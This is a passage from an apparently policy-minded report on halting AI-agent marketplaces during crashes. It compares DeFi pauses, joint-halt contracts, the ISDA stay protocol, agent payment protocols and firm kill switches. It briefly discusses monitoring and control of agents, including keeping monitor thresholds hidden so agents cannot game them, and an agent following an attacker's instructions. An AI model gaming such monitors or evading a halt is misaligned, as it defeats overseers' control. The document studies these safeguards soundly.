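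The pause stopped the existing code from running but left the hackers able to replace it. Hacken recommends automatically removing any signer who approves a suspicious transaction. It sells a tool that does this, but the diagnosis doesn't depend on the tool.

Elem and Talmon describe a slower response, in which the attack began at 15:46 and Radiant's council had paused its markets on three blockchains by 17:40. Hacken's starting time is more convincing because it comes from individual transactions, and The Block's *Radiant Capital appears to suffer $51 million exploit on its BNB Chain* also dates the first malicious contract to about 17:09. The council may still have finished pausing the remaining markets at 17:40.

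Radiant Capital then imposed a 72-hour delay on changes to its contracts and gave the power to pause to a separate multisig, according to its *Post-mortem*. If hackers took over the upgrade power again, the developers would have three days to notice. Reopening took much longer than pausing. Radiant unpaused one of the affected vaults on 27 November, six weeks after the attack.

### Token-holder votes and MakerDAO's shutdown module

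Many protocols let governance token holders vote on changes, usually with one vote per token. A vote has more legitimacy than a decision by a few signers, but Elem and Talmon find that governance interventions take days to weeks, which is far too slow to respond to a crash.

MakerDAO, the protocol behind the stablecoin DAI, had an Emergency Shutdown Module that let token holders close the whole system without a normal vote and return the collateral to users, provided they gave up enough governance tokens. This was more drastic than a halt, since the protocol would not reopen. MakerDAO, now called Sky, has retired the module. Elem and Talmon attribute this to the risk that someone would trigger it maliciously and the huge cost of unwinding everyone's positions. They know of no major protocol that has carried out such a shutdown in a crisis.

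### Stopping a whole blockchain

Validators are the computers that check new transactions and add them to a blockchain, and the people who run those computers. If enough validators stop, every market on that blockchain stops too, including markets with no pause function.

In October 2022 a thief exploited the bridge between BNB Chain and other blockchains, in an attack that Elem and Talmon value at $570 million. Validators agreed to stop producing blocks, which limited the losses but also stopped everyone else's payments and trades. Berachain's validators did the same during the 2025 Balancer attack, because an exchange on that chain had copied Balancer's code.

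Sui's validators used a narrower method in May 2025, after a theft from Cetus, an exchange on that blockchain. They listed the thief's addresses in their software and refused transactions from them, which froze $162 million without stopping other users. Moving the money back without the thief's signature required a vote weighted by stake, meaning the tokens that people lock up to help secure the blockchain. The vote passed with 90.9% of the stake.

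Gnosis Chain similarly let a small group freeze funds quickly while a larger group decided later what to do with them. During the Balancer attack, the board that runs its bridge stopped several major tokens from leaving. In December 2025, after a vote, validators adopted new rules for the blockchain that recovered $9.4 million of the frozen funds.

These lists work because a theft involves particular addresses that validators can block. In a crash, validators would have to reject all trade in one item, so they would need to identify every contract that sells it.

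Since January 2026 the Linea blockchain has been able to block individual transactions. Developers who build on Linea can specify outcomes that must never occur, such as a healthy loan falling into default within one transaction. Linea's sequencer, the system that orders transactions before the blockchain records them, simulates each transaction and drops any that would produce one of these outcomes. A marketplace could forbid any transaction that moves its price by more than 10%. That rule might block the sales by Wang and Saxena's simulated agents, which each sold everything in one order, but it would not block sales by thousands of agents that each sold a little.

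Base, the blockchain that carried most of the measured x402 payments, also has a sequencer, which Coinbase runs. A halt there would be quick to arrange, but Coinbase alone would control it.

### Proposals for agent markets

The circuit breakers in *Distributional AGI Safety* begin with higher costs for particular agents, which suits a smart contract. A program can raise its fees as sales speed up without anyone's approval, and each agent can decide whether a trade is still worth the price. The final step, a pause on all non-essential activity, is harder to automate because someone has to decide what is essential.

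The paper leaves open who should have the authority to halt agents. It proposes that "trusted and authorised overseers" be able to stop any agent, and adds that some automated systems may need the same power because people are too slow. It also calls for certified human overseers but doesn't specify who would certify them. It does provide a useful test for any halt on agents: overseers must also be able to track and stop work that an agent has passed to other agents, and resume it safely if the halt was a mistake.

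*Distributional AGI Safety* also recommends hiding the details of the monitoring system from agents so that they can't game it. That conflicts with putting the halt in a public contract, because an agent that can read the threshold may rush to sell just before the price reaches it. But keeping the rule secret would weaken the claim that agents' owners accepted it.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues, several of whom also wrote *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose three tiers of oversight. AI overseers would watch the market in real time, enforce basic rules and flag signs of fraud or wider danger. An automated system would then place temporary holds on accounts or transactions while it collected evidence. Human experts would review only the most serious or unusual cases.

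Holds on single accounts suit fraud better than a crash. They don't help if hundreds of agents are selling and none has broken a rule, so the overseers would need the power to hold a whole market. The paper doesn't say who would run the overseers or how an owner could appeal. It suggests that regulators could revoke agents' credentials and even ban trade with unregistered agents, which would bring back the public authority that a protocol was supposed to make unnecessary.

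*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a fuller design, in which one set of institutions would write the rules for agents, another would carry out the work, and a third would judge it. Disputes would go to a "Judicial DAO" (a decentralised autonomous organisation, governed by its members' votes). This would separate the people who can order a halt from those who review it. But agents would have to use a blockchain and token promoted by Ruan's own foundation, and the working paper has not been peer reviewed.

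### Copies of a protocol need their own halts

Pausing one protocol doesn't pause others that run the same code. Bankless cites a count of 27 copies of Balancer's second version. When Balancer paused its v6 pools, the copies stayed open, and attackers took about $3.8 million from one called Beets. The Sonic blockchain froze most of that money, but the thief bypassed the freeze. Each blockchain had to improvise its own response.

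Protocols could share a circuit breaker, a single contract that records whether trade in an item is paused. Every market that sells the item could check the contract before each trade. A common standard such as ERC-7265 would make this easier, because developers wouldn't have to agree on a new design each time. Markets on different blockchains would also need a reliable way to share the pause status.

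Owners could tell their agents to buy only from markets that use the shared breaker. A seller who moved to an unprotected market during a crash would then find fewer buyers. But people may not pay attention to halt rules in quiet times. Balancer's users, for example, left money in v5 pools long after the power to pause them had expired.

Stopping the blockchain is a cruder option because it also stops unrelated payments. It halts every market on that blockchain, but agents on other blockchains can keep trading.

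### Attacks on the power to pause

Anyone who can stop a market is a target for bribery, hacking or threats. *Payload PR* acknowledges that outsiders might coerce Balancer's governance into pausing its pools and removing everyone else's right to unpause them. A competitor or a trader betting on a falling price could have a motive to do the same in an agent marketplace.

Developers can reduce this risk by limiting what the power can do. Lido, a protocol that lets people earn rewards on cryptocurrency they lock up, uses a contract called a GateSeal, which sets which committee can trigger a pause, which contracts it affects, how long it lasts and when the committee's power ends. The committee can't change these settings. Someone who stole its keys could use them to pause the contracts for a known time, but not to take funds.

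Fixed limits can also end a pause too soon. The GateSeal's documentation warns that the pause may end before Lido's voters decide what to do. Expiry dates protect users from a permanent pause power, but one left Balancer's v5 pools exposed. A council that had to win a new vote every year would be a reasonable compromise, since its power would lapse only if voters wanted it to.

Splitting powers between groups helps protect against stolen keys. At the lending protocol Euler, code changes take effect only after a delay, during which a security council can cancel them. The security firms on that council are different from the ones that can pause the protocol. A thief would have to compromise both groups to do what the hackers did to Radiant.

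Security companies may end up holding much of the power to halt trading. After the Balancer attack, Hypernative asked for permission to pause pools and whole vaults in Balancer's third version as well, according to the proposal on Goverland. Its response in November is a good reason to trust it. But if dozens of agent marketplaces hired the same company, one false alarm or stolen key could halt them all, so its halts should be brief and easy for each market's council to override.

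### Venue C with its own breaker

If venue C holds 10,000 hours and $20,000 in stablecoins, an hour costs $2. Many smart-contract markets set prices by keeping the product of the two balances constant, here 200 million. When agents sell hours to C, it holds more hours and fewer dollars, and the price falls. Ignoring fees, selling has these effects:

| Hours sold to C | Stablecoins paid out | Price of an hour |
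|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $2.00 |
| 541 | $1,026 (5%) | $1.80 |
| 1,111 | $2,000 (10%) | $1.62 |
| 1,952 | $3,267 (16%) | $1.40 |

If sales have removed a fraction *f* of the stablecoins, the price is (1 − *f*)² times its starting value. C could therefore use an outflow limit of about 5% as a price breaker that trips at $1.80. This wouldn't require the faulty feed, because the contract can read its own balances.

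The breaker would also be cheap to abuse. A competitor could stop C whenever it wanted by selling 541 hours worth $2 each for $1,026, a loss of about $55. The loss grows with the size of the pool, so it would be about $55,000 if C held a thousand times as much. C could also borrow the 15-second test from US price bands and halt only if the price stays low for that long. Other agents would then have time to buy the cheap hours, and the attacker would have to keep selling to trigger the halt.

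The automatic halt could last 15 minutes. During that time an emergency council of, say, five people could find the fault in the feed. Three members could sign to extend the halt once, for up to an hour. Only a vote could change these rules, and any change would take effect after 72 hours. To reopen trading, the contract would collect orders and match them at a single price.

A halt cannot stop D, the direct deals between pairs of agents, unless the two agents also use a contract. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests that smart contracts could hold the buyer's payment until someone has checked the seller's work. If both sides adopted such a contract, it could check C's breaker before releasing any money. The halt would not affect agents that pay by bank transfer.

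A and B run on company software, so C's code can't stop them. C's halt is visible on the public ledger, so A and B could program their systems to halt at the same moment. If they don't, the agents that C turned away will sell on A and B instead. C's depositors would still benefit if the price recovered within 15 minutes, because they would have avoided buying hours as the price fell. If it didn't recover, cheaper hours on A would drag C's price down after C reopened.

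## The case for halts agreed among marketplaces

When smart-contract market C halts, platforms A and B stop only if their owners choose to. The owners could sign an agreement in advance that every member will halt trade in an item at the same moment if that trade meets an agreed condition.

An agreement among marketplaces to halt trading could work in several countries without any of them passing a law. A US platform and a European one can sign the same contract, and courts in both places already enforce contracts. The marketplaces' operators would write the terms, so they could correct a bad threshold without waiting for a legislature. US exchanges already run the price bands on individual stocks through a joint plan, although the SEC has to approve it.

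An agreement would also give B something to cite when a halt costs its customers money. Each member would include the halt in its terms of service, and customers would accept those terms before they traded.

### The terms of a joint-halt agreement

Members need a single trigger, or they will halt trading at different times. A neutral company could calculate an average price for cloud-computer hours across A, B and C, weighting each marketplace by its share of the previous month's trade. If the average fell 10%, from $2 to $1.80, all three would halt.

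This trigger would be harder to abuse than a breaker on one venue. Someone selling only on C would have to push C's price down 45% to trip it. With the pool in the earlier example, that would cost about $1,800, compared with $55 to trip C's own breaker.

The neutral company would then send a halt message with a cryptographic signature, which only the holder of a key can make but anyone can check. Without the signature, anybody could forge a halt. The message would name the item and the start and end times. The agreement would have to define what a halt covers. Reid and colleagues warn that two organisations' agents can attach different meanings to the same word, such as "deadline" or "authorised". Members would need to agree, for example, whether a deal goes ahead if the agents have accepted it but not yet paid.

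Each member would have to refuse new trades from the start time, even if it thought the halt was a mistake. It would also have to check for halts just before completing each trade. Reid and colleagues give an example of an agent that checks its $20,000 spending limit only once, at the start of a negotiation lasting several days. The owner then cuts the limit to $10,000, but the agent closes the deal at the old limit. A member that checked for halts only when an agent logged in would make the same kind of error.

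Penalties should come from a deposit that each member pays in advance, because suing a foreign company takes far longer than a halt lasts. An arbitrator could settle disputes using a shared log in which each member signs the record of its own trades.

The agreement would set a time for the marketplaces to reopen through a joint auction. The neutral company could run the auction, since no platform wants a rival to set its opening price.

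New venues should be able to join on the same terms after paying a deposit and passing a test. Members can't force a new venue to join, but they can deny it the combined price data if it refuses.

### The ISDA stay protocol

Banks have already used a private contract to make a pause work across borders. The pause applied to derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. They usually let one side end them at once, or "close out", if the other side fails. When many firms close out together, as they did after Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, one bank's failure can become a wider crisis.

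Several countries responded with laws that let officials impose a stay, a suspension of the right to close out, usually for a day or two. The stay gives them time to rescue the bank or move its contracts to another one. But a national law may not bind a contract written under another country's law.

If a British bank fails while it has a contract with a US bank under New York law, UK law suspends the US bank's right to close out the contract, but a New York court might not apply UK law. JD Supra's *Orderly Unwinding* describes the danger that firms in several countries will end their contracts before regulators can coordinate.

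In November 2014, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body, published a protocol whose signatories accept the stay of a failed bank's home country as a term of their contracts with each other (ISDA, 2014). The New York court then only has to enforce the contract. One signature covers a firm's contracts with every other signatory, so the first 18 banks could amend contracts between as many as 153 pairs of banks without negotiating each one.

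The protocol took a little over a year to write. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, committed to a contractual solution at the G20 summit in 2013, and the protocol took effect for the 18 banks on 1 January 2015. JD Supra calls it an interim measure, because matching laws would take longer to coordinate. A 2015 version also covered deals in which firms lend or borrow securities, and 21 banks signed it at launch, according to ISDA (2015). By November 2024 that version had 400 parties, ISDA reports.

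Regulators had to push firms to sign. A firm that accepts the stay gives up its chance to leave a failing bank first, and gains little unless others do the same. Investment funds also owe duties to their clients, which make it hard to give up a valuable right for nothing. Signing was voluntary at first, but regulators had already promised rules to encourage wider use, according to Mondo Visione's *ISDA Publishes 2014 Resolution Stay Protocol* (2014). By 2016 they were requiring firms to accept the stays, as Markets Media's *ISDA Launches Resolution Stay Jurisdictional Modular Protocol* (2016) describes. In 2017, US regulators finalised rules requiring the largest banks to put the stays into their contracts. A fund that refused would then have struggled to trade with those banks.

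The protocol shows that a contract can make a halt apply across borders, but it relied on conditions that agent marketplaces would lack. It extended stays that national laws had already created, and officials decided when a stay began, whereas A and B would have to create their halt from nothing. ISDA's first signatories were also banks that regulators already supervised closely. And the stays haven't yet had their hardest test, because UBS took over Credit Suisse in 2023 without the formal procedure that would have triggered them.

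### Shared monitoring and graduated breakers

Reid and colleagues give the most detailed list of controls for markets under federated governance, where several organisations' agents trade under common rules. Some of the controls are promises the organisations make to each other, and others belong in the infrastructure their agents share.

The organisations should promise to report incidents to each other, share monitoring data and test their agents together. In the cloud-computer example, A's staff saw a rush of sell orders but not its cause. Under a reporting duty, the first member to notice the misplaced decimal point would have had to tell the others. The members could also require customers to disclose which AI model their agents run on. A's staff would then have learned that many sellers were making the same mistake.

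Shared infrastructure would monitor all the agents for signs that they are acting together, such as customers switching between marketplaces in unison, and feed what it finds to a tiered circuit breaker. The breaker could first cap how many hours each agent may sell per minute, and pause all trade only if the selling continued. Because a cap is easy to impose and remove, members could accept more false alarms than they would for a full halt.

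Reid and colleagues also recommend that members agree on a joint response plan before anything goes wrong. They propose it for data leaks, but members need one just as much for a faulty price feed. The plan would name the people to call and the evidence each member must save.

Reid and colleagues would hide a circuit breaker's trigger from participants when the breaker protects a shared resource. In an agreement among marketplaces, as in a smart contract, a secret trigger is hard to reconcile with customers' consent, and the operators who know it may run their own agents, which could exploit it. Members could publish the threshold for a full halt and keep the earlier limits confidential.

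Building the infrastructure may be harder than writing the contract. Different vendors' identity systems don't yet work together, and no institution has clear responsibility for connecting them. Reid and colleagues also call choosing thresholds "non-trivial" even when one organisation sets limits for its own agents.

### Halt features in today's agent protocols

A joint halt has to reach the software that agents use to trade. The main protocols for agent commerce work one task or one purchase at a time, and so do their ways of stopping:

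| Protocol | Who develops the standard | What a participant can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Linux Foundation | One task |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | FIDO Alliance | One purchase |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | OpenAI and Stripe, which created it | One checkout |
| x402 | x402 Foundation | One payment |

The A2A specification has operations for sending messages and listing or cancelling tasks, but none for closing a market. An agent that lacks authorisation for a task can pause it, and a chain of agents can pause in turn until the request reaches a person. The current draft doesn't define how to revoke that authorisation, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026).

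A2A's signed agent cards are a model for the signed halt message. Each agent can publish a card that describes it and gives its address. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that attackers have copied trusted cards and changed only the address, so the protocol now allows cards to be signed. Developers can also add extensions to A2A, as Google did with AP2, so a group of marketplaces could write one for halts without changing the core protocol.

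AP2 lets an owner sign a "mandate", a digital permission to buy within stated limits. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends that a mandate last no longer than the task needs. The sample mandates in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* last an hour, so expiry alone wouldn't stop an agent during a 15-minute halt. A seller that rejects a mandate must return an error, but none of the four standard errors means that trading has halted. They all concern faulty or unsuitable mandates. Payment companies may cancel payment tokens they have already issued, but this is meant to stop an agent from spending the same permission twice.

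The *Agent Governance Protocol*, from the banking standards group BIAN, makes a similar criticism of AP2's earlier version, in which removing an agent from the approved list meant updating every payment processor by hand. BIAN promotes its own protocol as the remedy.

AP2 could support a halt through a new limit for mandates, which anyone can define. An owner could then sign a mandate that is valid only while no halt is in force. The limit would apply at every seller that uses AP2, including sellers in direct deals. Because a seller must refuse a mandate containing a limit it doesn't recognise, one that had never heard of the halt agreement would have to refuse the purchase or ask the owner to approve it in person. The obstacle is adoption. Lumar (2026), which analyses websites, found no verified use of AP2 in live trade by outside companies as of 28 July.

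The first version of ACP, from September 2025, lets an agent cancel a checkout and gives each payment token a maximum amount and an expiry time. Lumar points out that a web crawler can't detect whether a shop uses ACP or AP2. Outsiders couldn't tell from a shop's website whether it would honour a halt, so a halt agreement would need a public list of members.

The x402 payment flow, as the x402 Foundation describes it, has no step for checking whether trade is suspended. A seller or facilitator can refuse a payment, but this affects only its own customers. Coinbase is large enough to have a wider effect. If its facilitator went offline, most x402 sellers couldn't verify payments until they found another, according to BIIA's *x402 Foundation Launches Under Linux Foundation With 40 Members*. That would stop purchases of everything those sellers offer, including in markets that weren't crashing.

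The Linux Foundation (2026) announced that the x402 Foundation began operating on 14 July 2026 with 40 members. These include Amazon's cloud business and Google, so the foundation would be a natural place to agree on a standard halt message. But its fund exists to raise and spend money on the open-source project (Linux Foundation, *The x402 Foundation Directed Fund Participation Agreement*), which is a different job from supervising traders.

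### The temptation to stay open

A venue that stays open while others halt can win their customers. Suppose venues X and Y each earn $100,000 in fees every 15 minutes. If either stays open during a crash, the crash continues and costs each of them $150,000. If one halts alone, the other picks up 60% of its business. Compared with an ordinary 15 minutes, the results in thousands of dollars are:

| | Y halts | Y stays open |
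|---|---|---|
| **X halts** | X −100, Y −100 | X −250, Y −90 |
| **X stays open** | X −90, Y −250 | X −150, Y −150 |

Venues X and Y each lose less if both halt than if both stay open. But each loses less by staying open whatever the other does, so neither halts. If Y halts, X loses $90,000 by staying open and $100,000 by halting. If Y stays open, X loses $150,000 by staying open and $250,000 by halting.

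Let *f* be a venue's fees, *h* its loss from the crash, *m* the share of business that moves, and *p* the penalty for staying open. A venue that breaks a joint halt gets *mf* − *h* − *p*, and one that honours it gets −*f*. Joint halting is stable when

*p* ≥ (1 + *m*)*f* − *h*

In this case a penalty of just over $10,000 is enough if each venue trusts the other to halt. With a penalty of $50,000, X would still stay open if it expected Y to do so, because it would lose $200,000, including the penalty, compared with $250,000 if it halted. A penalty above *f*, here $100,000, makes halting the better choice whatever Y does. The penalty must be larger if some breaches go unnoticed, and must exceed $200,000 if auditors catch only half of them.

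Marketplaces could instead rely on reputation, with each refusing to halt trading to help any marketplace that broke the last halt. That threat is weak when halts are as rare as they were in the US stock market before 2020, because few companies would give up a profit today to protect a favour they might need in 20 years.

Reid and colleagues also doubt that voluntary restraint can survive competition. They cite simulations by Piatti and colleagues in which groups of LLM agents with neutral instructions shared a resource such as a fishery. In most rounds, the agents soon used up the resource although they could have sustained it. An organisation that told its agents to hold back would lose out to others that didn't. The simulations tested agents, not the companies that run marketplaces, but the incentive is similar. Reid and colleagues add that people have sustained shared resources where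 they had monitoring, enforceable quotas and sanctions that rise with repeated offences. A halt agreement could also escalate its sanctions, from a fine for a first breach to expulsion for a third.

### Competition law

An agreement among rivals to stop trading can look like a cartel. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had made its members cut their telephone connections to a Texas securities dealer. The US Supreme Court ruled against the exchange under antitrust law and held that its role under securities law didn't excuse it, because it had refused to tell the dealer why or let him respond.

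Marketplaces could reduce this risk by using an automatic trigger, admitting any venue that meets published conditions, and giving reasons when they expel one. They should also avoid showing each other their customers' orders, since that information would help them fix prices. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank messaging network, in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. In a halt agreement, the neutral company could similarly see every member's prices and send out only the halt message.

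Even so, lawyers may tell a large platform not to sign a halt agreement without a regulator's approval. A law exempting qualifying agreements would be much shorter than one creating a halt authority, but it would bring back some of the delay the agreement was meant to avoid.

### The four venues under an agreement

Suppose A, B and C sign before the price feed fails. When the average price passes $1.80, the neutral company sends its signed message to all three.

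| Venue | How it takes part | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A (40%) | Signs the contract and pays a deposit | Trade stops |
| B (30%) | Signs the same contract | Trade stops at the same time |
| C (20%) | Its voters change the program to obey the signed message | Trade stops, unless nobody can change the program |
| D (10%) | Owners put a halt condition in their agents' mandates | Trade stops only between agents that use such mandates |

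The agreement could cover 90% of the market, compared with 70% under the public halt, because C can voluntarily accept a rule that no official could impose on it.

Whether A and B would sign depends on how many of the orders they turn away come back later. In the earlier example, a 15-minute halt cost A $400,000 and B, in proportion to its trade, $300,000, twice what the crash cost them. But an agent that needs a computer will probably still need one 15 minutes later. If two-thirds of the delayed orders come back, a joint halt costs A about $133,000 and B $100,000, less than the $200,000 and $150,000 they would lose in the crash.

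B would still be tempted to cheat. If it stayed open and took 60% of A's business, it would gain $240,000 and lose $150,000 to the crash, leaving it $90,000 ahead. To make halting worthwhile, the penalty would have to exceed $190,000, almost twice what the halt costs B. Because a smaller venue has more of its rivals' business to win, the agreement shouldn't set deposits in proportion to size.

A new venue could still stay outside the agreement. Losing the combined price data might not deter it, so buyers would have to press it to join. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations let their agents deal only through infrastructure they trust. A company that depends on cloud computers, for example, could limit its agents to venues that have signed the agreement. That works only if enough buyers care about halts before a crash, when a non-member's lower fees or longer hours are easier to notice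 than the protection halts offer.

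## The case against any market-wide halt

A halt agreed among platforms A, B and C would cover 90% of trade in cloud-computer hours, and most of the people it stopped would have had nothing to do with the faulty price feed. A hospital that needed an extra computer that afternoon could not rent one on any of the three. Sellers would lose revenue, because they cannot store unused hours and sell them later.

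Opponents of a market-wide halt accept that agents sometimes need to be stopped, but they want each owner to stop its own agents and each venue to make its own decisions, with nobody able to halt the whole market. Few people have defended this position in full for agent marketplaces. The case for it draws on financial economists, critics of AI kill switches, blockchain developers and security practitioners, some of whom support halts in other settings.

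### How a halt can speed up a crash

Fear of a halt can cause the selling that the halt is supposed to stop, as Chen, Petukhov and colleagues argue in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). Their model has one stock and two kinds of investor, who disagree about what the stock will be worth at the end of the day. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy extra shares. This is safe enough while the market is open, because an optimist can sell some shares whenever the price falls. But if a circuit breaker closes the market for the rest of the day, a further fall could leave an optimist owing more than the shares are worth. Optimists therefore start selling before the market closes, so that they are out of debt by the time it does.

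An early version of the paper by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) gives the details. Without a circuit breaker, the price *S* depends on how much of the total wealth each group owns:

1/*S* = *w*/*S*ₒ + (1 − *w*)/*S*ₚ

Here *w* is the optimists' share of the wealth, and *S*ₒ and *S*ₚ are the prices the stock would have if only optimists or only pessimists traded it. If optimists own 90% of the wealth, the price stays close to *S*ₒ. But when the breaker trips, the price has to equal *S*ₚ, even if pessimists own very little, because optimists can no longer borrow and the price must be low enough for pessimists to put all their money into the stock.

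In the main example, the breaker trips after a 5% fall and the stock's underlying value varies by about 3% a day. A quarter of the way through the day, price swings near the trigger are almost twice as large as they would be without a breaker. The price is also up to 1.2% lower.

These larger swings make the price more likely to hit the trigger in the next few minutes than it would be without a breaker. This magnet effect makes thresholds hard to choose. Regulators who count how often prices fell by 5% before a breaker existed will underestimate how often a 5% breaker will trip.

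Chen and colleagues tested the model on trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that volatility and trading volume rose as the index approached the nearest trigger, with volatility rising faster the closer it got. This fits the magnet effect, but prices tend to swing more in any large fall, so the test can't fully separate the effect of the breaker from the effect of the fall itself.

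The model also assumes a market that works perfectly, with no panic or faulty price feeds, so it measures the harm a halt does much better than the benefits. In the 2024 version, a breaker can make investors better or worse off overall, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risk or to speculate irrationally. The model's halt also lasts until the end of the day. Three-quarters of the way through the day, when a halt would be shorter, the breaker lowers the price by at most 0.3%. A 15-minute halt would probably have a much weaker magnet effect.

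Hui Chen, one of the economists, does not want to abolish circuit breakers. He told Vereckey that thresholds should be wide compared with a market's normal swings, and that regulators should look for direct evidence of disorder as well as falling prices. But he saw no obvious dysfunction before the four US halts of March 2020 and thought the market would probably have been fine without them. The exchanges' working group had concluded that the halts calmed the market.

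A halt also stops prices from passing on news. Winkelmann and Yao (2026), in *Breaking news*, studied halts in S&P 500 futures that began immediately after the release of economic data. Around these halts, prices moved away from the level the news justified, usually overshooting it. If a fire destroyed a data centre, the price of cloud-computer hours would normally rise and owners would postpone work that could wait, but during a halt nobody would get that signal.

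### China's four days with a circuit breaker

China's stock market had most of what agent marketplaces lack, including a national regulator and an index covering the whole market. Its market-wide circuit breaker halted shares and index futures together, but it still failed within a week.

China's stock market circuit breaker took effect at the start of January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved 5% from the previous close, and the market closed for the day if it moved 7%. On Monday 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5%. When trading resumed, the loss reached 7% in seven minutes, according to Chen and colleagues. On Thursday both triggers tripped again, and the market closed within half an hour of opening, after 13 minutes of trading. That night the authorities suspended the breaker, which Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit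 Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) calls the shortest-lived trading rule in the history of China's markets.

Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) reports that the regulator said the breaker had done more harm than good but was not the main cause of the slump. *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from the Bank of Finland research institute BOFIT, reports other reasons to sell that week. A six-month ban on share sales by major shareholders was about to end, and a survey of manufacturers had been weak. So it is hard to know how far prices would have fallen without the breaker.

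The triggers were also badly chosen for such a volatile market. BOFIT notes that they would have suspended trading 20 times in the previous summer. The triggers were only two percentage points apart, compared with six for the first two US triggers, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had to act quickly. China's experience is therefore strong evidence against tight thresholds, but weaker evidence against halts in general.

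Agent marketplaces would be likely to repeat the mistake, because nobody has a long record of their prices from which to choose a threshold.

### Agents trade too many things to halt as one market

The S&P 500 is a useful trigger for halting trade in US shares because they tend to fall together in a crash. Agents buy shares, electricity plans, data and computing time, and no index could show that all of these were in trouble at once. If one of these markets crashed, a halt on all agent trade would mostly stop healthy markets.

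The scope of a halt on "AI agents" is also hard to define. Reid and colleagues point out that rule-based automation has the same loop of planning, acting and observing as an LLM agent. A halt on everything with such a loop would cover pricing software that companies used long before LLMs. A narrower halt would require a way to identify the kind of software that placed each order.

Agents that run on different models can also respond to a crash in opposite ways. When Wang and Saxena showed three LLMs a falling share price without any news, GPT-5.6 Luna never traded. DeepSeek V4 Flash often sold if it was already losing money, while Gemini 3.5 Flash bought more in up to two-thirds of cases if it had just acquired its position. A halt would stop the agents that buy as well as those that sell.

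This variety is less reassuring when the news is alarming. Gemini and DeepSeek sold in every test that included a fake headline about a company, and Luna sold in 77% of them. Also, many supporters of halts would stop trade in only one item at a time. The argument is therefore strong against a single switch for all agent trade and weaker against a circuit breaker that covers only cloud-computer hours.

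### A shared switch could serve censors and incumbents

Whoever has the power to halt agents' purchases of cloud-computer hours for a good reason could also use it to stop them from buying a banned book or renting a computer for a newspaper. Agents make this kind of censorship easier because a government can add an item to a list that every venue checks, instead of having to find each reader or seller.

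Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, makes a broader version of this argument about the House kill-switch bill. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he says the power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency. He also expects companies to meet the official standard and then stop competing to be safer. In a marketplace, owners might likewise neglect to set limits on their agents if they expected an authority to step in.

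Large companies could also use a halt to their advantage. They would probably supply much of the data and staff needed to run one, and a platform losing customers to a cheaper rival could describe the price war as a crash to justify a halt. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, calls it "dangerously unclear" who would use an AI kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified.

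Thierer's prediction is about a power that nobody has used yet, but governments do sometimes exceed their powers, as the US Treasury did when it sanctioned Tornado Cash. A halt set off by a fixed price trigger and limited to 15 minutes would be much harder to use for censorship than one a minister can order at will, so the argument counts most heavily against discretionary halts.

### Rules that nobody can override

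Many blockchain developers believe that people can trust a market because nobody can change or suspend its rules. If a council can pause a contract, users have to trust the council's members as well as the code, which anyone can inspect.

Agents need this certainty when they make promises to strangers. Reid and colleagues list smart contracts as a way for agents to make binding commitments. Suppose a seller's agent guarantees that a buyer can purchase 100 hours at $2 each at any time this month, and the contract holds the hours as security. The guarantee is worth most when the price jumps to $5, which is also when a council is most likely to pause trading.

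The thefts from Balancer and Radiant Capital support both sides of this argument. Balancer's older pools lost more because nobody could pause them. But hackers could rob Radiant only because its developers had the power to change its code and the hackers stole that power.

The argument rules out an emergency council, or any outside authority whose orders the contract must obey, but not automatic halts. A circuit breaker written into a contract from the start, with a fixed trigger and length, is itself a rule that nobody can override, and the buyer in the example could read it before accepting the guarantee.

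### How a firm can stop its own agents

Firms can limit their agents in advance. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in agentic commerce, recommends separating the software that decides on a purchase from the software that controls the money. With that separation, an agent that misreads a price or follows an attacker's instructions still can't exceed its spending limit. *Agent Contracts* (2026) proposes a monitor outside the agent that checks its use of time, money and other resources after every action and stops the agent when it reaches a limit. The monitor doesn't need the agent's cooperation, but it can't interrupt an action partway through.

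A firm can also revoke the credentials that let an agent act on its behalf. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking one agent's authority should also cancel every credential derived from it, including those of other agents it had delegated work to. Copies of the agent also couldn't trade once sellers had received the revocation. The contract between the parties would determine the legal status of anything the agent tried to do afterwards.

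Companies already sell such controls. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, announced Agent Kill Switch in 2026. An operator can stop a single request, a session, one agent or, in an emergency, a customer's whole account. A soft stop lets the agent finish its current work, while a hard stop cuts it off. The product also revokes the agent's tokens, records who ordered the stop and can restore the agent later. These are MuleSoft's own claims, and it also promises that a false alarm will interrupt an agent for only seconds. That may be true of the software, but restoring the agent can't recover a sale it missed while stopped.

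OpenAI's responders must pause a suspicious agent unless they decide within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. That may be fast enough to respond to a security breach, but a flash crash could be over within half an hour.

Security practitioners tend to favour local controls like these. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, who considers a universal kill switch almost impossible today, tells IT Brew that companies should control their own agents and keep other people's out of their systems. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert would give each agent an identity that the company can revoke, and Jim Sherlock of ProCircular recommends credentials that expire. All three are discussing a kill switch for AI, not a trading halt. They also work for companies that sell security products or services, so they gain if firms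 take this advice.

Firms can stop only the agents they know about. MuleSoft cites a survey of 306 security chiefs in which fewer than half could identify every AI agent running in their organisation.

### A crash that every firm's rules allow

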